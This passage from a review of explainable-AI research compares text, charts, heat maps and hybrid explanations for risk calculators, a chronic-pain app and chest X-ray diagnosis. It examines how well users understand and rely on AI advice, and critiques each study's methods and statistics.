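At the end, participants rated the system on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The group with no explanation gave an average score of 50, and the groups with words, graphics and both gave 58, 59 and 60. Ratings were therefore higher with an explanation but almost the same across the three formats, whereas participants' answers to the questions did differ between formats. Usability scores still rose with the number of correct answers (correlation 0.41), even though participants did not know their marks.

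Satisfaction can be a much poorer guide than this. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming a US Social Security pension. A third got informative explanations, a third got explanations that only repeated what they already knew, and a third got none. People found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying. In a later test that offered no help and paid a bonus for accuracy, only those who had received informative explanations earned more than the group that had received none.

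Self-assessment may also fail when an explanation is not fully accurate, which is when users most need it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted parts of a line chart, and varied how accurately the highlights showed what the AI had used. People's self-ratings tracked their success at prediction only when the highlights were completely accurate. Users of a real system usually can't tell whether an explanation is that accurate.

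People can even rate an explanation more highly where it helps them less. In *Graphionale* (2026), diagrams of an AI's reasoning helped people judge when to trust it on verbal problems but made their judgement worse on visual ones, yet people viewed the diagrams more favourably on the visual problems than on the verbal ones.

The answers 124 people gave to Nyberg and colleagues' questions are better evidence that a hybrid explanation aids comprehension than favourable ratings from a larger group would be. Truss and colleagues, for instance, report that adding text to charts helped in all seven of their scenarios, but their only evidence is ratings.

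Earlier advice to combine formats for Bayesian networks was also based on participants' opinions. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), Butz, Schulz and colleagues asked 20 people about four ways of explaining a network for a murder case and concluded that graphics with short, precise text would suit most of them. They measured how well people felt they could reach a conclusion, but not whether that conclusion was correct. Most participants in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) also said that visual aids helped them follow the text.

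Babakov and colleagues later tried the same method on the general public. They recruited 124 people and analysed the answers of 88. Participants saw a prediction about car damage, then an explanation that combined text with a coloured network. Most agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. No one saw the text or the network alone, and there was no test afterwards, so the ratings can't show what either format contributed.

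The comments were more useful than the ratings. Several people noticed that the text described how each piece of evidence shifted the probabilities, while the network often showed only the final values. They struggled to match the two. Nyberg and colleagues' animations avoid this problem by showing the probabilities change one step at a time, in the same order as the text.

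## Cancer risk and chronic pain explained to patients and the public

QCancer is a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from facts such as age, smoking and symptoms. When researchers added a chart showing how much each fact contributed to the estimate, British family doctors did not trust or follow the estimates any more than before, perhaps because they found the chart hard to understand. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tested other explanations of the same calculator, varying both the method of calculating the reasons and the format. Members of the public stood in for patients, and medical students for doctors.

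### Removing one fact at a time

Joyce Acorn, a fictitious patient in the experiment, is 65 and smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She has indigestion, trouble swallowing and a poor appetite. QCancer calculates her risk of gastro-oesophageal (stomach or gullet) cancer as 31.90%. Both methods explain this figure by comparing her with a baseline patient, a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke.

The simpler method, Occlusion-1, gives a removal-based explanation. It replaces one of Joyce's facts with the baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records how much the estimate changes:

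contribution of a fact = f(Joyce) − f(Joyce with that fact at its baseline value)

Here f is the calculator's estimate. Nyberg and colleagues defined the contributions in their Bayesian networks in much the same way. Subtracting each contribution from 31.90% gives the estimate Joyce would have had without that fact:

| Joyce's value | Baseline value | Contribution in points | Estimate with the baseline value |
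|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | None | +30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age 65 | 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | None | +22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | Non-smoker | +17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | None | +11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index 30.6 | 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

The contributions add up to 108 percentage points, although Joyce's whole risk is only 32%, because the facts reinforce one another. Suppose two symptoms each multiply a patient's risk by ten, so that it rises from 0.3% to 3% with either one and to 30% with both. Removing either symptom lowers the risk by 27 points, so their contributions add up to 54 points, but together the symptoms raised the risk by only 29.7 points.

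SHAP's averaging avoids this double counting. In the invented example, each symptom adds 2.7 points if it comes first and 27 if it comes second, so each gets the average, 14.85, and the two add up to 29.7. But a SHAP value no longer shows what would happen if one fact were different.

Rago and colleagues expected people to find Occlusion-1 easier for this reason. They also call its explanations actionable because each number points to a change in the input that would alter the estimate, but this overstates what a patient could do with them. Joyce can't change her age, and her indigestion is a possible sign of cancer, so treating it would not make her less likely to have the disease. Her weight is partly within her control, but anyone who read the last row as advice would conclude that she should not lose weight.

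### Bars, sentences and a missing version

Participants saw SHAP values as a bar chart, and Occlusion-1 values as either a bar chart or text. A short introduction above each version explained what the percentages meant. The text version used lines such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)".

The wording is ambiguous. A reader might take 30.793% as a relative increase and conclude that Joyce's risk would be about 24% without the symptom, when the calculator would put it at 1%. The charts also use percentages, so they don't resolve the ambiguity. "Percentage points" would have been more accurate, though perhaps no clearer to a patient. The three decimal places also suggest a precision that no estimate of cancer risk has.

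The researchers did not include a text version of SHAP because they could not find wording that was both faithful to the method and easy to follow. The experiment therefore has three of the four combinations of method and format. The two charts differ only in content and the two Occlusion-1 versions only in format, but the SHAP chart and the Occlusion-1 text differ in both.

### Finding the biggest number without knowing what it means

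The analysis covered 94 members of the public, recruited online, and 69 medical students with an average age of 22. Everyone judged four patients, two with the SHAP chart and two with one of the Occlusion-1 versions. Each person saw both methods but only one Occlusion-1 format, so the test of format compares different people and is less sensitive.

Most people could pick out the most important fact. Of the public, 72% named it correctly for at least three of the four patients, as did 86% of the students. The harder question asked which of four descriptions explained what the percentages meant. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers report the results as odds, which work out roughly as follows for a typical participant:

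| Chance of choosing the right description | SHAP | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% | 24% |
| Medical students | 24% | 39% |

Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing, and the difference between the methods was not significant in either group. These results are poor, given that the introduction on the previous page defined the percentages in nearly the same words as the correct answer.

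The question may have been too fussy, as the researchers partly concede. One of the wrong answers was that a percentage is the portion of the predicted risk associated with that fact. Many people would naturally read a bar this way, and this reading is close to what SHAP calculates. For Occlusion-1 it is a serious mistake, because Joyce's "portions" would add up to more than three times her risk.

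Rago and colleagues combined the chart and text versions of Occlusion-1 when they analysed these answers, on the grounds that format was irrelevant to recognising a definition. Their measured comprehension therefore can't show whether people understood text or charts better. What they found out about format comes from ratings, on scales from 0 to 10:

| Average rating | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
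|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding, public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Perceived understanding, students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |
| Trust, public | 4.82 | 5.06 | 5.41 |
| Trust, students | – | 6.03 | 5.66 |

The last row omits the students' mean trust in SHAP charts because the figure printed in the paper, 6.73, looks like a copying error. It conflicts with the paper's statement that both groups trusted those charts least, and the same mean and standard deviation appear in the students' ratings of how well they understood the text.

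Format affected how well the public felt they understood the explanations. They rated the Occlusion-1 text about a point higher than the chart with the same content (p = 0.030), but rated the Occlusion-1 and SHAP charts almost the same. The students rated the Occlusion-1 text and chart alike. Method may have mattered more to them, as they rated the Occlusion-1 chart half a point higher than the SHAP chart, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

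Trust did not differ significantly between text and chart in either group. The students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart (p = 0.035), which is an effect of the charts' content.

Rago and colleagues conclude that format is "often the critical factor", but only one of the four comparisons that change only the format supports this. They also cite the finding that Occlusion-1 scored clearly higher than the SHAP chart for perceived understanding when shown as text but not when shown as a chart. However, a significant result and a non-significant one don't necessarily differ from each other, and among the students the two hardly differed. Members of the public seem to have felt they understood sentences better than bar charts, but it is unknown whether they actually did.

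### Patients who struggle with percentages or charts

Neither experiment measured participants' skill with numbers or charts, which varies widely among patients. Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, cite estimates that about 22% of Americans can solve only one-step number problems, the lowest level of numeracy, and that about a third have low graph literacy, the skill of reading charts. A typical numeracy question asks people to convert 1% into a number out of 1,000.

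People with low numeracy can greatly overestimate how well a treatment works. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which people read that 5 of 100 patients who took a drug died, compared with 80 of 800 who did not take it. The drug halves the risk of death, from 10% to 5%, but someone who compares only the 5 deaths with the 80 will think it prevents nearly all of them. Psychologists call this mistake denominator neglect. When people saw only the numbers, 71% of those with low numeracy overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy.

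Icon arrays are the usual remedy. These are grids, typically of 100 small figures, with the affected people in a different colour, so the patient sees the whole group as well as the cases. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, concludes from earlier research that icon arrays reduce denominator neglect and that adding them to numbers helps even people with very low numeracy. However, *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* mentions a clinical study in which patients who saw icon arrays as well as numbers were worse at recalling the exact figures soon afterwards, although they understood the general message just as well.

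It is less clear whether icon arrays work better than other charts. Scalia and colleagues randomly assigned 407 people to see either an icon array or a bar graph of the risks of stroke and death five years after three treatments for a blocked neck artery. They chose participants so that about half had made at least one mistake on a seven-question test of numeracy and graph literacy. Participants then answered three questions about which treatment had the highest or lowest risk. In the icon array group, 61% answered all three correctly, compared with 59% in the bar graph group, and the difference was not significant at either level of skill. Most people preferred the bar graph when they saw the two displays side by side, even though it had not led to better understanding.

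Both displays had the numbers printed on them, so people could have answered without using the pictures. That may be a good reason to print the numbers, but it makes the trial a weak test of the pictures. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, another randomised survey, found that people liked an icon array of 100 human figures best and also read it correctly most often. An array of 100 circles came next, followed by plain words.

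*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids, notes that visual displays help patients with low numeracy, but that graph literacy, the ability to read charts, predicts who benefits from them. A patient who is weak at both has less to gain from a chart. A designer who knows only that a patient struggles with percentages therefore can't tell which format will help.

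These trials are about showing a risk, which is easier than explaining one. An icon array can show Joyce's estimate by colouring in 32 of 100 figures. It can't also show her Occlusion-1 contributions, because difficulty swallowing would need 31 of those coloured figures, age another 29 and indigestion 22 more, making 82 when only 32 are available. SHAP values would fit because they add up.

### An app for people in chronic pain

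Szymanski and colleagues worked with Belgium's largest occupational health service to develop an app for people with chronic pain in their muscles, bones or joints. The app recommends something to do and then explains why, whereas a calculator like QCancer leaves patients to ask what they should do about the result.

Users record each flare-up of pain in a logbook. A chatbot asks how bad the pain was, what they were doing, and how they reacted. The system then chooses among 39 short lessons using hand-written rules based on the knowledge of six ergonomists and prevention advisers and a physiotherapy researcher. For example, someone who was frightened and thought "Why is this happening to me?" might get a mindfulness exercise, while someone who stopped all activity might get advice to take a short break and then switch to a lighter activity.

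For the frightened user, the graphic lists all the themes the app detected in the logbook entry and highlights negative emotions as the most important. The text says that the app detected negative emotions, that such emotions make pain feel worse, and that mindfulness can reduce them. The hybrid combines the text and the graphic.

The two single formats therefore differ in content. The graphic covers everything the user entered, but only the text gives the medical reason for the advice. Some participants took the graphic for a summary of what they had typed, not an explanation. People who prefer the hybrid may be choosing it more for the extra information than for the combination of formats.

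In the first stage, 249 people used the app for four months with either the text or the graphic, assigned at random. The researchers used this stage to improve the app and don't report a comparison of the two groups, which could have been a rare test of explanations in daily life. Users complained that some recommendations and texts were too general. For instance, the advice on managing activity was the same whichever activity had caused pain, so the ergonomists wrote more specific versions.

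There is also no evidence that either format helps with the pain itself. In *Evaluating the Impact on Pain Perceptions, Pain Intensity, and Physical Activity*, Keyaerts, Szymanski and colleagues followed 66 hospital employees who used the team's app for 24 weeks. The employees' tendency to fear the worst about their pain fell slightly, but their pain and daily step counts did not change significantly overall. Everyone had the same app, so the pilot can't show whether the app caused the improvement or what its explanations contributed.

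### Text added to a graphic, and a graphic added to text

The second stage compared the formats. Its 262 participants were recruited online and had had chronic pain for at least three months in the previous three years. They entered details of a recent flare-up and received recommendations explained in one format, either text (143 people) or the graphic (119). After rating the explanations, they entered details of a different flare-up, saw the hybrid format, rated that, and said which format they preferred.

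Most people preferred the hybrid to the single format they had started with. Among those who started with the graphic, 83.7% preferred the version with added text, and among those who started with text, 73.7% preferred the version with an added graphic. The two groups gave different reasons. About 69% of those who gained text said that it made the explanation more insightful, for example by adding detail. Only about 35% of those who gained a graphic said the same, and about a quarter said that the graphic made the explanation more engaging.

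Szymanski and colleagues infer that text is the more valuable addition. They contrast this with lay users' preference for graphics in low-stakes tasks such as choosing news, and suggest that people care more about information when their health is involved. The reasons participants gave support the inference about text, but the percentages alone are weak evidence for it. A simple test of the ten-point difference, on groups of this size, gives a p-value of about 0.05. The percentages may also come from smaller groups, because neither corresponds to a whole number of people out of 119 or 143. The paper may have left out participants who chose the middle of the scale, which meant liking both.

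The suggestion about high stakes is harder to accept. The news and pain studies used different graphics and texts, and no one in the pain study chose between text alone and a graphic alone. Its participants were also recalling past pain for a paid survey, so the stakes were lower than for a patient during a flare-up.

A more basic problem is that everyone saw the hybrid last. By then they had practised with the logbook and could see that the researchers had added to the first version, which may have encouraged them to call the hybrid an improvement. But boredom could have lowered their second set of ratings. Showing some people the hybrid first would have revealed how much the order mattered.

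### A preference that the ratings do not explain

Szymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction, although people should have rated the hybrid higher if it were much better. People did find the hybrid more useful than either single format (p < 0.001 for both).

That result is puzzling, because the same paper gives the average change in each rating for people with low and high need for cognition, and the changes in usefulness are tiny or negative. On a scale from 0 to 100, they are:

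| Change from single format to hybrid | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +1.9 | −4.0 | 0.024 |
| Transparency | +1.9 | −3.7 | 0.027 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.0 | −3.9 | 0.076 |
| Satisfaction | −1.4 | −5.2 | 0.110 |
| Usefulness | +1.6 | −3.9 | 0.039 |

If the two halves were about equal in size, usefulness fell by about one point on average. This analysis leaves out the people whose score was exactly in the middle, only about 27 of them. Each would have had to raise their rating by about 39 points to turn the fall into an overall rise of even three points.

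The reported gain in usefulness comes from a rank-based test, which could detect an improvement if most people raised their ratings slightly while a few lowered theirs a lot. But the average changes for transparency were nearly the same, and the test found no effect there (p = 1.00). It is hard to see how both results can be right unless the ratings had a very unusual spread, which the paper doesn't describe.

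The abstract of the journal version, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), also describes a study of 262 people, but it reports that the hybrid significantly increased trust, transparency, persuasiveness, usefulness and satisfaction. If these are the same ratings, four results have changed from no detectable difference to a significant gain. Satisfaction is the hardest to reconcile because it fell in both groups in the earlier table. A new analysis might explain the change, for example by comparing people differently. The two versions also give different sizes for the first stage, 249 and 282 people.

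The preference for the hybrid is the more reliable finding because it is large and doesn't depend on these ratings. Testing whether combining formats raises patients' trust or satisfaction will require another experiment, preferably one that varies the order.

Neither the preference nor the ratings measure comprehension, as Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge. They note that lay users can misunderstand an explanation without realising it, as happened with the news charts. The researchers could have used a short quiz to ask participants which part of their logbook entry had led to the mindfulness exercise. They could also have planted bad recommendations, since participants could already choose "none". The CourseMapper experiment lacked this direct test too.

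### People who enjoy thinking

People with a high need for cognition were less positive about the fuller explanation, which may seem odd. Szymanski and colleagues point out that most participants agreed with the recommendations and so had little reason to want more information. They cite the music experiment by Millecamp and colleagues, in which explanations helped listeners with a low need for cognition more.

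The effect is small and may not be real. The two groups differ by about six points on a 100-point scale, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. The researchers tested five ratings against two traits, and none of the results would remain significant after a standard correction for ten tests. Other research shows no consistent pattern. The *Survey on Individual Differences in Visualization* (2020) describes an experiment in which people with a higher need for cognition tended to sort values more accurately with a heat map, but not with a radar chart. The survey calls for more research because the results conflict.

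Even if the effect is real, it doesn't justify giving people with a high need for cognition a different format. They preferred the hybrid about as much as people with a low need for cognition did, averaging 4.07 against 3.99 on a five-point scale where 5 is a strong preference for the hybrid.

The second trait, ease of satisfaction (how readily a person is pleased in general), had a much larger influence on the ratings, whatever the format. People who scored high on it gave trust ratings averaging 72, and those who scored low averaged 56. This gap is far wider than any that the format produced, so in a small study, an explanation could seem better than it is if more easily pleased people happened to be in the group that received it.

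### Showing the detail only when someone asks

Some participants in the pain study found the hybrid overwhelming at first glance, and others saw no point in the graphic. The researchers propose progressive disclosure, which means showing the essentials first and the rest after a tap or on a second screen. They would keep the hybrid as the default but reveal either its text or its graphic only on request. They also suggest breaking the text into short chunks and highlighting key words.

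Patients in another study used explanations in roughly this way without being told to. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023) tested a dashboard that combined several kinds of explanation. When asked how a patient could lower their risk, 68.6% of the patients used the dashboard's recommended changes. They then used the displays that compared their health measurements with recommended values to see why those changes would help. Patients over 50 had trouble with the tasks of suggesting what to change and comparing themselves with other patients, which is a reason to keep the first screen simple.

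But people often don't open the extra details. In the hotel experiment with clickable explanations, hardly anyone who saw text opened the guests' comments on a particular feature. Hiding part of a hybrid explanation could therefore leave most users with a single format. Szymanski and colleagues did not test their proposal, so it isn't known how many people in pain would tap for the rest, or whether those who most needed it would do so.

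Which part is hidden also matters. In the pain app, the graphic is the better candidate for the second screen, because the text gives the medical reason for the advice and more people said they gained insight when the text was added. For a cancer estimate, Joyce might first see a sentence such as "Your estimate is high mainly because you have trouble swallowing and are 65", then tap to see the six bars. Any warning about how to read the bars, such as that they don't add up to her risk, should appear with them and not behind another button.

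## Chest X-rays read by doctors with text, heat maps or both

Most people in the chronic pain study preferred text with a graphic, but the study didn't test whether the combination helped them reject bad advice. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with doctors and medical students, who judged an AI system's suggestions about chest X-rays. The suggestions, 30% of which were wrong, came with text, a heat map, both, or no explanation.

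### Two explanations from one image model

Both kinds of explanation came from the same neural network. Its first part, the image encoder, divides an X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid and produces 1,024 numbers for each square. Each number measures how strongly a learned visual pattern appears in that square. The network pools each pattern's values across the grid and uses the results to score findings such as pneumonia.

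A saliency map, or heat map, is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image weighed most in a model's output. Kayser and colleagues made theirs with Grad-CAM, a widely used method from 2017 that works backwards from the score for one finding:

1. For each pattern and each square, the software calculates how much the score would change if the pattern's value there rose slightly. This rate of change is called a gradient.
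2. It averages each pattern's gradients over all 49 squares to get a weight for that pattern.
3. In each square, it multiplies every pattern's value by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it in.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to this formula:

heat in a square = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Each A is a pattern's value in that square, and each w is the pattern's weight. If there were only two patterns, with weights of 0.4 and −0.2, a square with values of 5 and 3 would total 0.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and show up in colour. A square with values of 1 and 4 would total −0.4, which becomes zero, so it would stay blank. The smooth colours on the finished map come from 49 totals, which are too few to outline a small abnormality.

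To produce the text, a second part of the network takes the same grid, together with the finding that the model has predicted, and writes an explanation word by word. It learned to do this from sentences in radiologists' routine reports, which describe where a finding is, how large or severe it is and how certain the radiologist feels. For pneumonia, it might write, "Patchy opacity in the right lower lung may represent pneumonia." (This example is invented.)

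Neither explanation is guaranteed to be faithful, that is, to reflect how the model reached its output. Each square in the encoder's grid also carries information from the surrounding image, so colour over one lung may partly reflect something elsewhere. Step 4 also deletes evidence against the finding. A heat map shows where the model found something but not what it is.

The text is less closely tied to the prediction. The network is trained to write what a radiologist would write, and it has the predicted finding before it starts writing. So it could describe an opacity in the right lower lung even if the pneumonia score came mostly from something irrelevant, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the film.

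Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether heat maps were faithful for newer models that take both images and text. They hid small patches of chest X-rays and recorded which patches changed the model's answer. They concluded that the heat maps were "reassuring but not faithful". One model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when given only the text, so a heat map could show little about how it used the image. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the same tests. The encoder in Kayser and colleagues' experiment with doctors is closer to those classifiers, but they did not check whether its heat maps were faithful.

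Heat maps from ordinary classifiers can look wrong to a doctor. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a radiologist with over ten years' experience scored explanations of 60 chest X-rays, including maps made with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. Most of these maps got 0 out of 3 for clinical relevance, and many highlighted healthy lung or areas outside the lungs. This is only one person's opinion, but the doctors in the larger experiment may have been given similar maps.

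### Eighty X-rays for each participant

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 people, mainly in the United Kingdom and Romania, ranging from medical students to trainee radiologists. All had learned to read chest X-rays and had taken a short screening quiz, but none was a specialist radiologist. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to disagree with the AI but might still benefit from its help.

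Each participant read 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. Each block used a different format, and the order was randomised. Each X-ray came with a short note about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI. Participants judged the finding to be not present, maybe present or definitely present, and rated how useful the explanation was. The researchers described each block as the work of a different AI model, so that participants' opinion of one format would not affect their opinion of the next. The best-performing fifth of participants earned double pay.

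The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right 70% of the time in every block. They also showed each image in all four formats, to different people, so that no format could benefit from an easier set of X-rays.

Three experienced radiologists decided by majority vote whether each suggestion was right. They also scored every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its clinical content was correct. The radiologists agreed only moderately about the findings, with pairwise kappa scores between 0.45 and 0.50 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Some of the answers counted as participants' mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

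### Good explanations of wrong advice

An explanation can be accurate even when the advice is wrong. For instance, a sentence might correctly describe a hazy patch in the left lung, although the patch is not the bleeding that the AI says it is. Kayser and colleagues therefore classified the advice and the explanation separately, counting an explanation as good if its score was in the upper half:

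| Combination | Advice | Explanation | Example | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Poor | The AI suggested atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung | The poor explanations helped participants notice the error |
| Confusing | Right | Poor | The AI identified aspiration, meaning inhaled food or fluid | Accuracy was lower than with no explanation |
| Misleading | Wrong | Good | The AI suggested alveolar haemorrhage, bleeding into the lung's air sacs | More participants accepted the wrong suggestion |
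| Convincing | Right | Good | The AI identified pneumonia | Accuracy was high, especially with text |

In the revealing and convincing cases, the quality of the explanation matches the quality of the advice, so anyone who judges the advice by its explanation will tend to be right. In the other two cases, judging the advice this way leads to mistakes.

### Text made participants agree more

Accuracy across all 80 images did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers analysed right and wrong advice separately. When the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 percentage points lower than with the hybrid and 6.2 points lower than with heat maps (p < 0.05 for both). When the wrong advice came with a good explanation, text made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than no explanation did.

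When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, however, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps and 5.7 points more accurate than with the hybrid. Both results fit a general tendency to agree with the AI more often when given text. Participants accepted its suggestion 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

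How much this matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. When 30% of its advice is wrong, a loss of 7.3 points on those images means about 2.2 extra errors per 100 X-rays. If the effect stayed the same when only 5% was wrong, there would be about 0.4 extra errors per 100, and doctors' extra agreement with correct advice might well outweigh them. But a hospital may care more about the few AI errors that only a doctor could catch.

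The hybrid did best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. The reported differences imply these accuracies:

| Format | Accuracy when explanation and advice matched | Hybrid's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 83.6% | – |
| Heat map | 79.1% | 4.5 points |
| No explanation | 77.3% | 6.3 points |
| Text | 76.5% | 7.1 points |

A doctor reading an X-ray can't know whether the explanation matches the advice. When they did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 points with the hybrid, although the second drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06). These losses help explain why the hybrid had no significant advantage overall.

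The hybrid might do more good and less harm in a hospital than in the experiment. The researchers deliberately chose images with a wide spread of explanation scores, but in their data, right advice generally came with better explanations than wrong advice. If explanation quality matches the correctness of the advice more often in practice than it did in the experiment, the hybrid would help more often than it hurts.

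The comparison of matched cases also has a weakness, because its percentages come from partly different sets of X-rays. The radiologists scored the text, the heat map and the two together separately, so an X-ray could count as a match for one format and not for another. For the condition without explanations, Kayser and colleagues had to sort the images by the average score of the other three conditions. The statistical model allows for some images being harder than others, which should remove much of this problem but perhaps not all.

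### After correcting for multiple tests

In an appendix, Kayser and colleagues correct for their many comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter thresholds for the smaller ones. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value would be compared with 0.05/20, the next with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on.

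The one effect that the researchers name as remaining significant after the correction is the hybrid's benefit when explanation and advice match. They acknowledge that some others are no longer significant. Before the correction, the hybrid's advantages over text and over no explanation had p-values below 0.005, while the main results on over-reliance were reported only as below 0.05. Only 24 X-rays had wrong advice. Over-reliance on text is better treated as probable until another experiment repeats it, although the abstract presents it as established.

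### Favourite formats and time spent

At the end, participants ranked the four supposed AI models. Text had the best average rank, although slightly more people put the hybrid first:

| Format | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 |
| Hybrid | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 |

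Participants also guessed that the model with heat maps was, on average, 17% less accurate than the one with text, though the predictions came from the same classifier. These doctors and students preferred text, but they did worst with it when the AI was wrong. Their preference was as poor a guide as that of the lay users in the news experiment, who preferred the graphic although they understood it less well.

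Time is a weak reason to avoid combining text and heat maps. Participants took seven seconds longer per X-ray with both than with no explanation, but only 0.3 seconds longer than with text alone, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that they took in the heat map at a glance or sometimes ignored it.

### Why a heat map might make people more careful

Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may trust text because it sounds assertive and human. The text would also have sounded familiar to doctors, since the network learned from radiologists' reports. To check a text explanation that mentions an opacity in the right lower lung, a doctor has to look for it on the X-ray and decide whether it is there. A heat map can be much quicker to check, for example when the colour is clearly in the wrong place, such as over the patient's shoulder.

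Added details can make text more persuasive without making people better at judging it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions before and after seeing a language model's advice. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it included a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. Physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time when it included a citation and 92% of the time when it didn't. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole difference.

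There is some direct evidence that an inaccurate heat map can serve as a warning. When participants in the X-ray experiment correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated less accurate heat maps as more useful. This was not true of text or of the hybrid format. The hybrid result matters because a heat map can correct for the persuasiveness of text only if the warning works when the two are shown together.

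Participants seem to have used the two formats together to work out when the AI was right. Heat maps might instead have made the AI look less competent, so that participants rejected more of its advice, good and bad. That would explain why the hybrid did better than text on wrong advice but worse on right advice with a poor explanation. But general distrust should have lowered accuracy in the matched cases, most of which probably involved right advice, and there the hybrid beat no explanation by 6.3 points.

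Heat maps don't always protect people from bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, some with help from a deliberately biased AI. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), the biased advice lowered accuracy by 9.1 points even when it came with explanations, which *AI Consilium* (2026) describes as visual. The explanations gave clinicians a chance to notice that something was wrong, but mostly didn't help them.

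### Newer experiments with doctors

The 2026 scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance using AI with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Given these mixed results, the type of explanation and the people using it probably matter more than whether an explanation is given.

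Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate more formats than Kayser and colleagues had tested. They included a written report, a chatbot conversation, and a bounding box, which is a rectangle drawn around the suspicious area. These are some of the average ratings out of 5:

| Format | Easy to understand | Usable in practice |
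|---|---|---|
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.88 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.36 |
| Box | 3.67 | 3.55 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.42 |

The box and report together scored higher than either alone, but adding a heat map to the report lowered the rating for practical use from 3.36 to 2.88. A box looks like a mark a colleague might make on the film, while a heat map spreads vague colour over a wide area. If doctors can use a box to check text at least as easily as they can use a heat map, a box would be the better format to combine with text.

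Wagner and Schlippe call the combination of box and report the most effective, but their survey mainly shows that doctors like it. Its test of decisions was too small to show effectiveness, because each participant saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per format. Half trusted the false diagnoses, and even with the box and report, 32% of the resulting diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false.

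*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested text from OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose language model. The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group had no AI, and the others saw a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

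Radiologists with the step-by-step text were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those with the brief answer, and 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list. Part of this advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with the step-by-step text, in 75% with the brief answer, and in 65% with the first diagnosis on its list. When the researchers analyzed only cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step text had no significant advantage. The advantage remained in another analysis that adjusted statistically for whether the model was right.

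The radiologists' response to wrong advice is more relevant to over-reliance. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the top diagnosis on the list 80.0% of the time, but the step-by-step text only 30.4% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. However, the radiologists followed the brief answer at almost the same rate, 30.6%, so it is clearer that the list increased their reliance on wrong advice. Perhaps they assumed that one of the five named options must be right. No one saw a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether one would have helped.

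### Skin photographs and plates of food

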